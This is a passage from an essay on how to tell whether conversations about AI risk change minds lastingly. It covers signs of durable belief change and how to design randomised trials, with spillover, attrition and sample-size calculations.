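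Another sign is that the listener can give the main reasons for their view and the best objection to it. Someone who is only being polite can repeat a conclusion, but reconstructing the argument takes some thought. Being unable to do this proves little, because people can forget their reasons for an opinion and still hold it.

Action is the strongest sign that a change has lasted when it takes some sacrifice, such as giving up an evening, donating money or facing an awkward moment with a sceptical colleague. Inaction is much weaker evidence that the change has faded, because a person can sincerely hold a belief and not have time to act on it. In the climate study, several methods strengthened beliefs or policy support, but none led people to do more of a time-consuming task that got trees planted, and some led them to do less.

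A listener can show any of these signs without agreeing with the speaker. Someone who can explain the argument accurately six months later, and say why they reject it, has probably taken more from the conversation than someone who only remembers that it was frightening.

### How an organisation could test its conversations

Before his study, Wilson thought it helped to point out to sceptics that no law of nature guarantees humanity will survive each new technology. He called this anecdotal and wanted to test it. An organisation that trains speakers could run a much stronger test than any individual.

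To test whether the change lasts, researchers would first ask people to rate their concern about AI risk from 0 to 100, in a survey that doesn't mention the conversation. They would then randomly assign each person to a gentle conversation, a blunt one or a chat about something unrelated. Everyone would answer the same question straight afterwards, a month later and six months later, preferably in surveys from a separate organisation. The researchers should publish their planned analysis before they start.

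The organisation could also vary listening and storytelling independently, as Santoro and colleagues did. It could use many speakers so that the results don't depend on one person's charm, as Kalla and Broockman did with 230 canvassers across their three experiments.

The organisers should assign whole households rather than individuals, because people talk to those they live with. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) reanalyses a trial in Birmingham, England, in which campaigners telephoned one voter in each of a random set of two-voter households before an election. The calls raised turnout by about 7 percentage points among those called and by about 10 among their housemates. If those housemates had served as the control group, the calls would have seemed to have no benefit.

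The organisers also have to report how many people in each group didn't reply. Suppose 300 people have the conversation, 200 of them answer six months later, and the effect among those 200 is 6 points. If the conversation had no lasting effect on the other 100, the average for all 300 is 4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated their results under unfavourable assumptions about who hadn't replied, and the AI systems were still more persuasive than the human persuaders.

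The number of people needed depends on how much their answers vary and how small a difference the organisers want to detect. A common approximation is

n ≈ 16(σ/Δ)²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of their answers and Δ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. One allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the other demands an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ, known as 80% power. The corresponding values from the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.84, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16.

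If the standard deviation is 25 points, detecting a difference of 7 points takes 16 × (25/7)², or about 204 people per group.

| Difference to detect (points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25 |
| 7 | 204 |
| 4 | 625 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. A study large enough to detect a 7-point effect on the day of the conversation is therefore far too small to detect the 2 points that might remain months later. Wilson had 25 readers for each text, enough to detect only a very large difference between the texts.

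Dropouts raise the number of people needed. If a third of the participants don't answer the last survey, the organisers have to start with 3,750 people per group to end up with 2,500. Adjusting for each person's first rating lowers the number needed, because much of the variation in later answers was there from the start. If the first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and 900 people per group are enough instead of 2,500.

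One speaker's impressions can't show which style produces more lasting change. A speaker who tries a gentle style on ten friends and a blunt style on ten others could reliably detect only a difference of about 32 points or more, which is larger than the effect of any conversation described here. Detecting a 2-point difference without using first ratings would take 5,000 conversations, or about 96 years at one new person a week.
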